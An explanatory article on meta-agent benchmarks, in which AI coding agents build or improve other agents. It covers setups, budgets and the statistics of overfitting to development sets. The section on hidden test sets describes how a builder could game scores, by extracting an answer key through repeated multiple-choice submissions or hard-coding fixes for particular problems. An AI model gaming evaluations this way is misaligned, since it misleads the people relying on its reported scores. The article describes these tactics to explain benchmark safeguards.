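# Meta-agent benchmarks: testing whether AI systems can build working agents

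## What is tested when an AI system is asked to build an agent?

A meta-agent benchmark tests whether one AI system can build or improve another. The system being tested writes a program, which researchers then run on a set of tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. The program's score becomes the score of the system that wrote it. The idea goes back to about 2024, and most of these benchmarks appeared in 2026.

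Meta-agent benchmarks are of interest partly for practical reasons. Companies use AI agents for more and more work, but engineers still build those agents largely by hand, watching an agent fail, rewriting an instruction, adding a tool and trying again. An AI system that did this well would save a lot of labour. A more speculative reason for interest is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements.

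A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, run code or look anything up. An *agent* is a program that calls a language model, usually many times, and acts on its output, for instance by running a command the model has written and sending the result back to it. The code around the model is called the *harness*, or "scaffold" in some papers. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and sets the order of steps and the rule for when to stop.

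### One example

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to write a program that solves problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The program has to call Qwen3-8B, a small language model with about eight billion parameters, to do the mathematics. The coding agent here is the *builder*, the program it submits is the *built agent*, and Qwen3-8B is the *inner model*.

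The builder has to fill in one function, `solve`, which receives a list of problems and a time limit and returns a list of answers. The builder decides how the function gets those answers. The simplest version passes each problem to Qwen3-8B once and returns the reply. A better one might ask the same question sixteen times and return the most common answer. Suppose the model gets a certain problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over the other 999 possible numbers. In sixteen calls, the right number appears about six times and few wrong numbers appear even twice, so the most common answer is almost always right, even though the model itself has not improved.

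Voting can also backfire. If the model makes the same mistake half the time, the vote selects the wrong answer, and the builder needs another approach, such as having the model write a short program to check its work. To find out whether voting helps, the builder can score its drafts on a *development set* of 60 problems from the 2022 and 2023 exams. The final score comes only from a *hidden test set* of 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams, which the researchers withhold until the builder has finished.

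In an ordinary benchmark, researchers would give the AIME problems directly to Claude Code and count the right answers. In the meta-agent version, the builder's own skill at mathematics matters only indirectly. It would gain nothing by solving every development problem itself, because those answers are useless on the hidden problems. It needs something closer to engineering judgement, because it has to guess which design suits this model, write and run it, work out why the agent failed some problems, and decide whether to patch the design or drop it. Lu and colleagues also see this as a way to get more use out of old benchmarks. Strong models score near the maximum on many tests when they take them directly, but the same questions become hard again when a system has to build an agent to answer them.

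### Why the inner model stays fixed

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the builder's goal as a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

$$\max_{H}\ \operatorname{average}_{x}\ \text{score}(H, M, x)$$

Here *H* is the harness, *M* is the inner model and *x* is a task. The score is what the harness gets when it runs on *x* with *M*. The average covers both tasks and repeated runs, because a language model can behave differently on two runs of the same task. The builder looks for the harness with the highest average. Only *H* appears under the "max" because the builder can change the harness but not the model.

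If builders could change which model an agent calls, the easiest way to improve the agent would be to edit the one line that names the model. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which builders improve existing agents, rules this out as a trivial solution. In its main comparison, every agent runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. When two built agents use the same inner model and are tested on the same tasks, any difference in their scores has to come from the harness or from luck.

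Agents that use the same model can score very differently depending on their harness. Lee and colleagues list agents from the public leaderboard of TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. The human-built agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score from 58.0% to 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top result from its published code, but without it the highest score is still 75.3%, which leaves a spread of 17 points from harness design alone. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the human-built agents score from 13.9% to 35.5%.

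A fixed inner model also limits what any builder can achieve. Siegel (2026), in *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, reports for Scale AI, the company behind VeRO, that editing the harness helped where success depended on tools and workflow, but not where it depended on the inner model's own reasoning. A lack of improvement on a hard science quiz may therefore reflect the inner model's limits more than the builder's, so ranking builders on such a task alone would be a mistake.

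### Building, improving and self-rewriting

The Meta-Agent Challenge gives the builder only an interface to fill in and a way to call the inner model. There is no starting agent to compare with, so researchers judge the built agent's score against a *human-built baseline*, an agent that people made and ran on the same tasks.

In VeRO, the builder receives a working agent and has to improve it. Ursekar and colleagues measure *lift*, the new agent's score minus the old one's. This lets them compare results across easy and hard tasks, but lift depends heavily on how good the original agent was. Raising a polished agent from 70% to 75% may be much harder than raising a sloppy one from 20% to 40%, which may only require fixing one obvious bug.

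An agent can also rewrite its own code, in which case the builder and the built agent are the same program. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the usual loop for coding: the agent edits itself, runs a suite of tests, keeps the new version if it passes more of them, and repeats. Two research systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, work this way. Unlike other built agents, the edited agent carries out the next round of edits, so a gain in one round could in principle help in the next. In practice, such systems tend to improve for a while and then level off.

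These designs are easy to confuse, and some benchmarks cover more than one. *AIE-Bench*, for example, tests both agents that improve another agent and agents that improve themselves. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Evo-Bench for agents that optimise their own harness, partly because earlier evaluations failed to separate gains in the harness from the strength of the underlying model. That problem is worse when the same model both optimises the harness and runs in it.

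### Early versions, 2024

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had an early family of tasks called "improve_agent". The agent under test had to run a second agent, work out why it failed, and fix it. The second agent's tasks were simple, such as counting the files in a directory that were about machine learning.

Brown, Labib and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Enhance*, wanted something with higher stakes and described their work as first steps towards a "meta-benchmark". Their July 2024 project plan, also titled *Auto-Enhance*, has a "top-level agent" (the builder) improve a "reference agent", whose tasks come from existing benchmarks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and hazardous knowledge. The plan includes one small trial, in which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rewrote the prompt of a one-billion-parameter model that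 had to decide whether a paper's abstract was about AI safety. Two simple human prompts had scored 0% and 24%; GPT-4o's two prompts scored 40% and 44%. GPT-4o had a lot of help, since its instructions named the function to change and the script to run. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the trial shows little more than that the procedure runs.

The workshop paper that followed reported that top-level agents made other systems more resistant to prompt injection (hostile text meant to make a model ignore its instructions) and fixed non-trivial bugs in harnesses. They also compared how well different language models operated the reference agents' harnesses, and made some progress on "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. The last two tasks involve choosing or altering the inner model, which the Meta-Agent Challenge and VeRO forbid. Auto-Enhance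 therefore covered a wider range of changes, but this makes it harder to tell where any improvement came from.

In August 2024 Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, came at the problem from another direction. They wanted a method for inventing better agents, and they had GPT-4 write agents that ran on the older and cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers supplied a framework of under 100 lines that handled chores like calling the model, which left GPT-4 a single function to write. Their procedure, Meta Agent Search, runs as follows:

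1. An archive starts out with known human designs and their scores.
2. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design in words, writes it as code, and twice reviews the result for novelty.
3. The procedure scores the new agent on validation questions, which serve as a development set. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five attempts at repair.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

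After 30 rounds on grade-school mathematics in several languages, the best agent answered 53.4% of held-out questions correctly, against 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. The gap in reading comprehension was similar. In graduate-level science the figures were 34.6% and 31.6%, each with a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, which no arrangement of calls to the model can supply.

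On a set of visual logic puzzles, the method's best agent scored 13.7%, while the best human-designed agent scored 8.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Hu and colleagues chose which agents to report by their accuracy on the test questions. Every task in the study was a question that needed one answer, so no agent had to act in an environment over many steps. Hu and colleagues left applying the method to the builder itself for future work.

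### General coding agents take over in 2026

GPT-4 had a narrow role in Meta Agent Search. People had written the loop around it, which controlled GPT-4's input, when drafts were tested and how many repairs were allowed. Much of the later work focused on the design of that loop. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists methods that recombine ready-made modules and others that train a special model to generate agents. Another method, AFlow, treats the search as a tree and explores its branches much as a chess program does. Ursekar and colleagues point out that neither AFlow nor Hu's project treated the problem as an open-ended coding job like one a programmer might be given.

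Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026, comes close to doing that. The builder is Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a coding agent that people also use for everyday software work. A thin outer program still scores each draft and starts the next round, but it no longer selects what the builder sees. It saves the code, scores and full logs of every earlier draft in folders, which the builder searches with standard command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, the builder read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only after coding agents improved sharply around early 2026.

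The logs turned out to matter a great deal. On a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues ran the search with parts of the history removed:

| What the builder could read | Median draft (%) | Best draft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Hu and colleagues had shown their builder the code and scores of earlier agents but not the detailed logs of their runs, and had called analyzing such logs a promising next step. Lee and colleagues also gave two purpose-built search procedures, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, the same model and the same number of evaluations. The procedures' best drafts reached 43.3% and 45.6%, while drawing independent drafts with no search reached 44.2%, so the procedures added very little here. These scores are on the tasks that guided the search. On separate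 test questions, the agent from Meta-Harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human design.

The result on TerminalBench-2 is better known but weaker. Meta-Harness reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6 as the agent's underlying model, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a human-built agent that the search had used as a starting point. That is a lead of about one and a half tasks out of 89. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the final scoring, because they considered the set too small and too expensive to split. They checked the code for task-specific tricks, but this cannot replace testing on unseen tasks.

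In VeRO and the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builder runs the search and decides when to test a draft. A 2026 benchmark can therefore rank different coding agents as builders, whereas Hu and colleagues were testing a search method that used GPT-4 as one part. Lee and colleagues tried only Claude Code as the builder; *HERO* (2026) later reran their procedure with GPT-5 working through OpenAI's Codex tool. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, so its score reflects both. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Claude models work inside Claude Code and GPT models inside Codex, so a difference between their scores could come from the models or the harnesses.

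## How does one evaluation run from start to finish?

In a run of the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builder first writes and tests its agent for up to 12 or 24 hours with no human help. A script then runs the finished agent on the hidden test set and records a score between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues do this three times for each builder in each subject and report the average score.

### The builder's session

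The mathematics version starts with a file of instructions that gives the goal (the highest possible accuracy on AIME problems), the deadline, the agent's required form, and the rules. The builder may call only the copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers supply. It may not use another language model, run one of its own, or download the exams from the web.

The file also suggests making the model reason step by step, generating several solutions and taking a vote, adding a checking step, and turning problems into executable code. These suggestions affect how much credit a builder deserves for its design, because one that uses majority voting may simply have read about it in the instructions. The builder still has to find out which suggestions work with Qwen3-8B and how to combine them.

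The builder works inside a container, a sealed-off Linux environment with its own files. The container holds the specification for the agent, helper code for calling Qwen3-8B, and the model's public documentation. The builder can send the model any prompt and read the reply. It saves its agent in `agent.py` and lists any extra Python packages the agent needs in a second file, which the evaluation system uses to install them.

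The problems, their answers and the evaluation service are in a separate container. To test a draft, the builder sends the service the file's location and a time limit. The service runs the draft on the 60 development problems. It sends back the number and percentage correct and whether the draft got each problem right, but not the correct answers.

Testing takes up much of the session. The example in the instructions allows six hours to test a draft, which is half the time available, and the service runs only one evaluation at a time. The builder can get a quicker result by asking for just the first few problems, but a small sample is less reliable. Even on the full set, if one draft gets 44 of the 60 problems right and the next gets 46, the difference could easily be luck, because Qwen3-8B's answers vary between runs. The builder has to decide whether to repeat the test or trust the result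 and move on.

When development ends, the script takes whatever program is in `agent.py`, not a draft the builder has chosen, so a builder that runs out of time halfway through a rewrite may leave a broken agent behind. The script enters the container only at this point, with a secret code that the service requires for any run on the test set. It scans the builder's files for forbidden connections, runs the agent on the 60 hidden problems, and grades the answers. A separate auditing program then looks for signs of cheating.

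### The `solve` method

Lu and colleagues define the `solve` method formally as a mapping from problems to answers:

$$\text{solve}:\ \{(i, q_i)\}_{i=1}^{N} \ \to\ \{(i, \hat{a}_i)\}_{i=1}^{N} \quad \text{within } T \text{ seconds}$$

Here $q_i$ is the text of problem number $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the agent's answer to it, and $N$ is the number of problems. The simplest agent would look roughly like this, where `ask_model` and `last_number` each stand for a few more lines of code:

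```python
class MyAgent(BaseAIMEAgent):
    def solve(self, problems, timeout_sec):
        answers = []
        for p in problems:
            reply = ask_model(p.question)
            answers.append((p.idx, last_number(reply)))
        return answers
```

This version works through the problems in order and ignores the time limit. But `solve` receives all the problems at once, so a better agent could make quick attempts at all of them in parallel and spend the remaining time on those where its attempts disagree. The agent also has to keep track of the time. Several built agents held all their answers in memory until the end, hit the time limit before returning any, and scored zero.

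All five subjects use the same method, but the form of the answer differs. The answer is a whole number in mathematics, the letter of a multiple-choice option in science, and a Python program in programming contests. For software bugs, it is a patch (a set of edits to existing code). For command-line tasks, it is the state of the machine when the agent finishes.

### The optimisation problem

The whole challenge fits into one constrained optimisation problem. Writing *B* for the builder and *A* for the built agent, it is:

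$$\max_{A}\ \text{Score}(A, D_{\text{test}})$$

subject to

$$\text{Time}_{\text{dev}}(B) \le T_{\text{dev}}, \qquad \text{Cost}(B) \le R_{\text{dev}}$$

$$\text{Time}_{\text{test}}(A) \le T_{\text{test}}, \qquad \text{Cost}(A) \le R_{\text{test}}$$

The builder must find the program *A* that scores highest on the hidden tasks $D_{\text{test}}$. *A* can be any program that provides a valid `solve` method. The first pair of limits on time and on use of the supplied models and tools applies while the builder is working, and the second pair applies when the finished agent runs.

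Without the second pair, the builder could have Qwen3-8B answer every problem ten thousand times. In the formula, cost is a quota of calls and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). For mathematics, science and programming contests, though, the practical limit comes mainly from the hardware. Each evaluation gets its own copy of Qwen3-8B on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so the agent can use about as many tokens as that chip can produce before time runs out.

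On science questions, the built agent can also search the web, up to 2,500 times in each phase. That allows about 12 searches per question on the 198-question test set. The development set has 591 questions, so an agent that made five searches per question would use up the quota before finishing one pass. A builder that wants an agent to search that often therefore has to develop it on part of the set.

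The builder cannot solve the optimisation problem as written because it has no access to $D_{\text{test}}$. It can only try to raise the score on the development set, and the hidden score may not rise too if the agent overfits, becoming suited to the particular practice tasks. The next section covers overfitting.

### The five subjects

| Subject | Development set | Hidden test set | Inner model | Builder's time |
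|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2022–2023 (60) | AIME 2024–2025 (60) | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (591) | GPQA Diamond (198) | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench (732) | LiveCodeBench (323) | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| Software bugs | SWE-bench Verified (250) | SWE-bench Verified (250) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |
| Command line | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |

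In science and command-line work, the practice and test tasks come from different benchmarks. A builder might practise on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, and have its agent graded on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For software bugs, the practice and test tasks both come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, but few projects appear in both groups.

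Software and command-line tasks get more time because the built agent needs a full working session for each one. The paper's main text gives 24 hours, which doesn't quite match an appendix that says the best agents in these two subjects came from a 12-hour session.

The human-built baseline also differs by subject. For software bugs and command-line work, Lu and colleagues use Terminus-2 and OpenHands, two established agents that took people considerable effort to develop. For the other three subjects, the only baseline they describe is a minimal agent with standard prompts and no tuning. Matching the "human baseline" is therefore a much bigger achievement in the last two rows of the table than in the first three.

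### Singularity-Bench: a coding harness in six hours

Some benchmarks don't give the builder a large set of practice questions. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems six jobs from AI development, such as training a language model and building the software that serves one to users. One is a meta-agent task, in which the builder must write a harness for a coding agent.

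The builder has six hours, one GPU, and no internet access. It may use only Python's standard library, which rules out the packages people normally use to build agents. To test its harness, it can use up to five million tokens on the supplied language models. It also gets 20 million tokens for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can search the text by meaning.

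The researchers then run the harness on five tasks. Three involve writing a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a GPU as fast as possible. Each kernel gets a score between 0 and 1 based on whether it is correct and how fast it runs compared with a reference. The other two tasks involve fixing bugs in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The harness gets 1 for each bug it fixes and 0 otherwise.

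The harness attempts every task with three inner models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, which makes 15 results. The final score is the unweighted average of these results. The human-built baseline is Claude Code, run on the same tasks with the same three models.

The score is quite coarse because it averages only 15 results, so one successful bug fix raises it by almost seven points out of 100. One of the two bugs is also much harder than the other. The ten agent-built harnesses that Zhou and colleagues could test fixed one bug in 21 of 30 attempts and the other in only one. The harder bug therefore barely separates good harnesses from bad ones, and most of the difference in scores comes from the kernels and the easier bug.

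### VeRO: an existing agent to improve

VeRO stores its starting agent in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Whenever the builder edits a file, VeRO saves a snapshot. The builder can compare versions and go back to an old one if a change makes the agent worse.

To test a version, the builder submits a request naming the snapshot and the tasks. VeRO runs the agent, stores the results and subtracts one from the evaluation budget, which starts at eight in the main study. Each evaluation covers a full training or validation set, so eight evaluations run the agent on individual tasks roughly 400 to 800 times.

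VeRO also keeps *execution traces*, step-by-step records of each run that include the agent's tool calls, its intermediate reasoning, any errors and the score. In a typical round, the builder looks at some practice tasks and the traces of failed runs, guesses what went wrong, edits the code, and runs another evaluation.

The main study has five subjects, all with GPT-4.1 mini as the inner model:

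| Task | What the agent does | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that take several steps | 50 | 87 | none |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 98 | none | 100 |
| MATH | Solves mathematics problems | 59 | 60 | 486 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | Serves a shop's customers, using its tools | 100 | 20 | 115 |
| SimpleQA | Looks up short facts | 46 | 45 | 80 |

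At the end, Ursekar and colleagues pick the snapshot with the best validation score, so a bad edit in the last few minutes does no harm. Where there is no validation set, as in GPQA, they use the training score. GAIA's official test answers are private, so they use the same 87 tasks both to select the best snapshot and to calculate its final score, which probably inflates the GAIA results a little.

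For SimpleQA, the researchers kept only questions that three strong language models all got wrong when asked directly. An agent that relies on GPT-4.1 mini's memory is unlikely to do well on these, so the builder has to improve how the agent looks things up.

### What difference does the starting code make?

With little or no starting code, the builder must design the whole agent and get it running, and one fault can ruin the whole result. In Singularity-Bench, GLM 5.3 working in Codex scored zero on the harness task because a cut-off message corrupted its conversation history and ended the session, leaving only the starter code. The score is some evidence of how well GLM 5.3 and Codex work together, but almost none of GLM 5.3's ability to design a harness. In VeRO, a builder that crashed at the same point would still have had the original agent.

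Starting from a working agent puts more weight on finding and fixing faults. But lift depends on the quality of the original agent, as Ursekar and colleagues found when they ran 16 attempts at improving each of two agents. The simpler agent, Pawn, has four tools and a 25-line prompt. Knight has six tools and a 140-line prompt, and can read formats such as PDF and Excel.

On GAIA, the best attempt raised Pawn's score by 11.5 points and Knight's by 6.9. But the improved Pawn scored 31.0%, well below the 43.7% that Knight scored before any changes. Lift alone therefore doesn't show whether the resulting agent is good. Ursekar and colleagues also have no human results for comparison, so it is unclear how much an expert would have improved Pawn with the same budget.

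The builder's instructions mattered too. Averaged over three test sets, Pawn improved most when the builder had a "cookbook" of common agent designs, while Knight did best with short instructions and no cookbook. Each combination had only four attempts, so this may not hold up, but it suggests that a benchmark's results could depend partly on the wording of the assignment.

### How much should the builder see?

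In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builder learns which problems its agent failed but gets no record of what the agent did. To find out why Qwen3-8B goes wrong, the builder has to investigate, for example by calling the model and reading its replies. The challenge therefore also tests how well the builder runs its own experiments. The limited feedback also reduces the risk of leaking answers to the builder.

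A trace can show why a run failed. Ursekar and colleagues had Claude Code improve Terminus-KIRA on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the inner model. The traces of the failed runs showed that Haiku sometimes wrote a tool call as plain text where the program expected a structured record, which made the program crash. This fault caused 11 failures. With only right-or-wrong marks, the builder would have seen 11 failed tasks with no obvious connection.

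Two separate runs found the fault and eliminated the crash, but the agent then passed only three of the 11 tasks in one run and one in the other. Most of the remaining tasks failed for other reasons.

The evidence on how much traces help is mixed. Full logs made a large difference in the Meta-Harness experiment described earlier. In VeRO's main study, the average score across the five subjects started at 50%, and Claude Code raised it to 53% without VeRO's tools and 55% with them. Those tools include the traces, a library of agent designs and a convenient way to run tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces. The two-point difference is also too small to mean much with three runs per subject.

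VeRO gives the builder organised traces, so the builder never has to decide what to record, which is a large part of how people debug an agent. The benchmark therefore tests how well a builder uses good information, but shows less about whether it could have collected that information itself.

### Time, tokens or number of tests

A time limit is the most realistic kind of budget, but it makes results depend on speed as well as the quality of the builder's ideas. A builder gets fewer attempts in 12 hours if its model responds slowly or if it writes slow agents, which take longer to test.

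Counting evaluations, as VeRO does, removes these differences. It also makes financial sense, because tests can cost far more than the builder. One pass through Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Haiku costs about $180, while Claude Code's work in each of those runs cost around $3. But Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that two builders with eight evaluations each may use very different amounts of computing between evaluations. A builder could gain an advantage by thinking for hours before every test, because the budget does not count that time.

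The speed of the built agent does not count towards this budget either. One improved version of Knight scored 70.3% on FACTS, a test of answering factual questions by searching, up from 64.7%, but it took 108 seconds per question, up from 27. This looks like a clear success in VeRO, but it could have lowered the score under a tight limit on running time, like $T_{\text{test}}$ in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

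The size of the budget matters in some subjects and not in others. Ursekar and colleagues repeated their study with between 2 and 32 evaluations:

- On TAU-Bench Retail, the final score rose at every step, from 41.2% to 52.8%.
- On GAIA it went from 11.9% with two evaluations to 19.5% with eight, then fell to 17.0% with 32.
- On GPQA and MATH it hardly changed.

Builders might therefore rank differently with 32 evaluations than with eight, at least on the customer-service task. The paper does not test whether one long session with eight evaluations works better than eight short sessions with one evaluation each.

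In Singularity-Bench, the builder has six hours to write a harness that is then tested in 15 runs of up to four hours each, or 60 hours in total. It has little chance to try out long sessions, and some faults appear only in them. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in Claude Code, wrote a harness that shortened old parts of the conversation to save space but broke their format. The harness passed the scripted checks, but in 7 of the 15 final runs the company hosting the inner model rejected its requests. This setup tests foresight, which is valuable in an engineer, but gives the builder little chance to show how well it learns from failure.

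### One inner model or several

Keeping the inner model constant isolates the effect of the harness, but the result may apply only to that model. Part of a builder's work is adapting the harness to one model's recurring errors, such as stopping too early or misformatting tool calls. A harness full of such fixes may be useless or even harmful with a different model.

Singularity-Bench gives a striking example. Working in Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built harnesses with similar overall scores, 0.309 and 0.285. The scores with individual inner models are nothing like each other:

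| Inner model | GPT-6.1 Sol's harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.435 | 0.094 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.072 | 0.366 |

Zhou and colleagues traced much of this to specific faults. When GLM 5.3 ran out of space in the middle of a tool call, DeepSeek's harness copied the broken call back into the conversation, and the model's host rejected every request after that. GPT-6.1 Sol's harness accepted MiniMax M3's reports that it had finished when the work was wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol would have looked like a far better builder if GLM 5.3 had been the only inner model, and a far worse one if MiniMax M3 had been.

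VeRO uses one inner model during development, but Ursekar and colleagues later tested some of the finished agents with other models. One agent, which a builder had tuned for GPT-4.1 mini on TAU-Bench Retail, scored 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 59% for the original agent. The changes to a GAIA agent raised its score from 15% to 22% with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 26% to 21% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

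Using three inner models therefore gives a fairer picture of a harness, but it means running the final test three times, which may be one reason why Singularity-Bench has only five tasks. The three inner models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, are also among the builders that Zhou and colleagues tested, so the builder and the inner model are sometimes the same. A model might be better than other builders at compensating for its own weaknesses, or it might fail to account for them.

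## Why must the test set be hidden, and what does hiding it leave open?

While a builder works, it sees only its development score, which is usually too high. The builder may have stored answers to the development tasks in the agent's code, or it may have written many drafts and kept the luckiest one. A hidden test set addresses both problems because stored answers and luck don't carry over to new tasks. It leaves other problems open, most of which affect the Meta-Agent Challenge.

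### Storing the answers

*MirrorCode*, a coding benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how stored answers can ruin a test. An AI system has to rewrite an existing program from scratch. It may run the original and read the documentation, but it can't see the source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

If the system could see every test, it could write a program that looks up each input in a table and prints the recorded output. That program would pass every test but fail on any other input. Epoch AI therefore withholds some of MirrorCode's tests, 34% on average. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a lookup table built from the visible tests would not solve it.

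A builder in the Meta-Agent Challenge could make a similar table from the right-or-wrong marks it gets on the development problems. It could submit a draft that answers A to every multiple-choice question, then one that answers B, and so on, until it had the whole answer key. An agent containing that key would score 100% on the 591 development questions in science and gain nothing on the hidden ones. The rules forbid this, but no rule could easily exclude milder versions. For example, a builder might add a line to the agent's prompt that fixes one geometry problem and is irrelevant to every other problem.

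In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate holdout sets (tasks kept back for the final test) and that some had none. A lookup table could in principle get a perfect score on many of these benchmarks. They considered this worse than language models seeing test questions in training, because a developer can write the answers straight into an agent's code. Not all later work followed their advice to keep adequate holdout sets. Lee and colleagues (2026) had none for Meta-Harness's command-line tasks.

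### Picking the luckiest draft

A builder that stores nothing can still get an inflated score. Suppose it writes 20 drafts, each of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of AIME problems. The development set has only 60 problems, so the drafts' scores will differ by luck.

1. On average a draft solves 42 of the 60 problems. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) = 0.059, or about 3.5 problems.
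2. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The best draft's score is therefore too high by about 1.87 × 0.059 = 0.11. It scores around 0.81, although its true accuracy is 0.70.

With 591 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 0.019 and the error to about 0.035. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make it about a third as large.

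These figures assume that the drafts' errors are independent, which would be roughly right if each draft were tested on its own random set of problems. But all the drafts are tested on the same 60, and they will often fail the same ones. Suppose every draft solves the same 36 problems, fails the same 12, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 12. The average is still 42, but luck affects only 12 problems, so the best of 20 drafts scores about three problems too high, an error of 0.05 instead of 0.11.

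Correlation like this is common in practice. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise and fall together when the test data changed, apparently because the best entries used related methods and failed on roughly the same items. Drafts by a single builder probably have even more in common, so 0.11 is best read as a rough upper estimate for 20 equally good drafts.

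Real drafts also differ in quality, so it is still sensible to choose the one with the highest score. But that score is not a reliable measure of how good the draft is. Measuring that requires running the draft on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much selection alone can raise a score. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks, and left the harness unchanged. The agent made five attempts at each task, and any attempt that passed the task's own tests counted as the answer. The average score over three models rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. This is a good way to get work done when the tests are available. But since the score rose 14 points with no change to the harness, gains from a search that uses test results along the way need careful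 checking before anyone credits them to better design.

### What can be guaranteed about a development score?

If the builder fixes all its drafts before seeing any scores, there is a simple limit on how wrong those scores can be. For a single draft, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the chance of its score on *n* random tasks being off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With *k* drafts, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

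$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 drafts and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), every score is within 0.24 of its true value on 60 tasks and within 0.075 on 591. These limits are wider than the errors in the worked example because they cover unlucky samples as well as typical ones. The number of drafts has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. Increasing it to 2,000 raises the limit on 60 tasks only from 0.24 to 0.31.

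Builders, however, look at the score of one draft before writing the next, so the argument no longer holds. Hoeffding's inequality requires a draft to be independent of the particular tasks in the set, and a second draft written in response to the first one's results depends on those tasks.

The formula can still work if *k* counts every draft the builder might have written in response to any possible feedback. If the service returned only the number of correct answers on 60 problems, there would be 61 possible results and so at most 61 different second drafts, and the limit for the second draft would be 0.25. But the Meta-Agent Challenge marks each problem separately, which allows 2⁶⁰ possible results, or about a billion billion. After a single round of feedback, the limit rises to 0.61, which is too high to rule out much.

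No real builder has a different plan for each of those results, so the actual error will be much smaller. But Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows the danger is real. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers and keeps the ones that, by luck, score above half. The attacker then takes a majority vote among them, which adds up their small advantages on the scored items.

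Blum and Hardt's simulation used 4,000 answers for the leaderboard and held back another 8,000. The attacker's final list did much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the rest. Under this attack, the leaderboard's error grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers the leaderboard uses. The error therefore grows much faster with additional submissions than it would if it depended only on the logarithm of k.

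### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In 2015, two groups of researchers each found that releasing less information about a holdout set makes it possible to use the set repeatedly without overfitting to it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a procedure named Thresholdout. The builder has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through the procedure, which works as follows:

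1. The builder submits a draft, and the procedure scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, say within 0.01 plus a little random noise, the procedure returns the training score. The builder learns only that the draft has not overfitted.
3. If the scores are further apart, the procedure returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

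A builder that rarely overfits can make a very large number of queries, because most of the replies reveal almost nothing new about the holdout set. The added noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here it keeps the builder from learning much about any one task.

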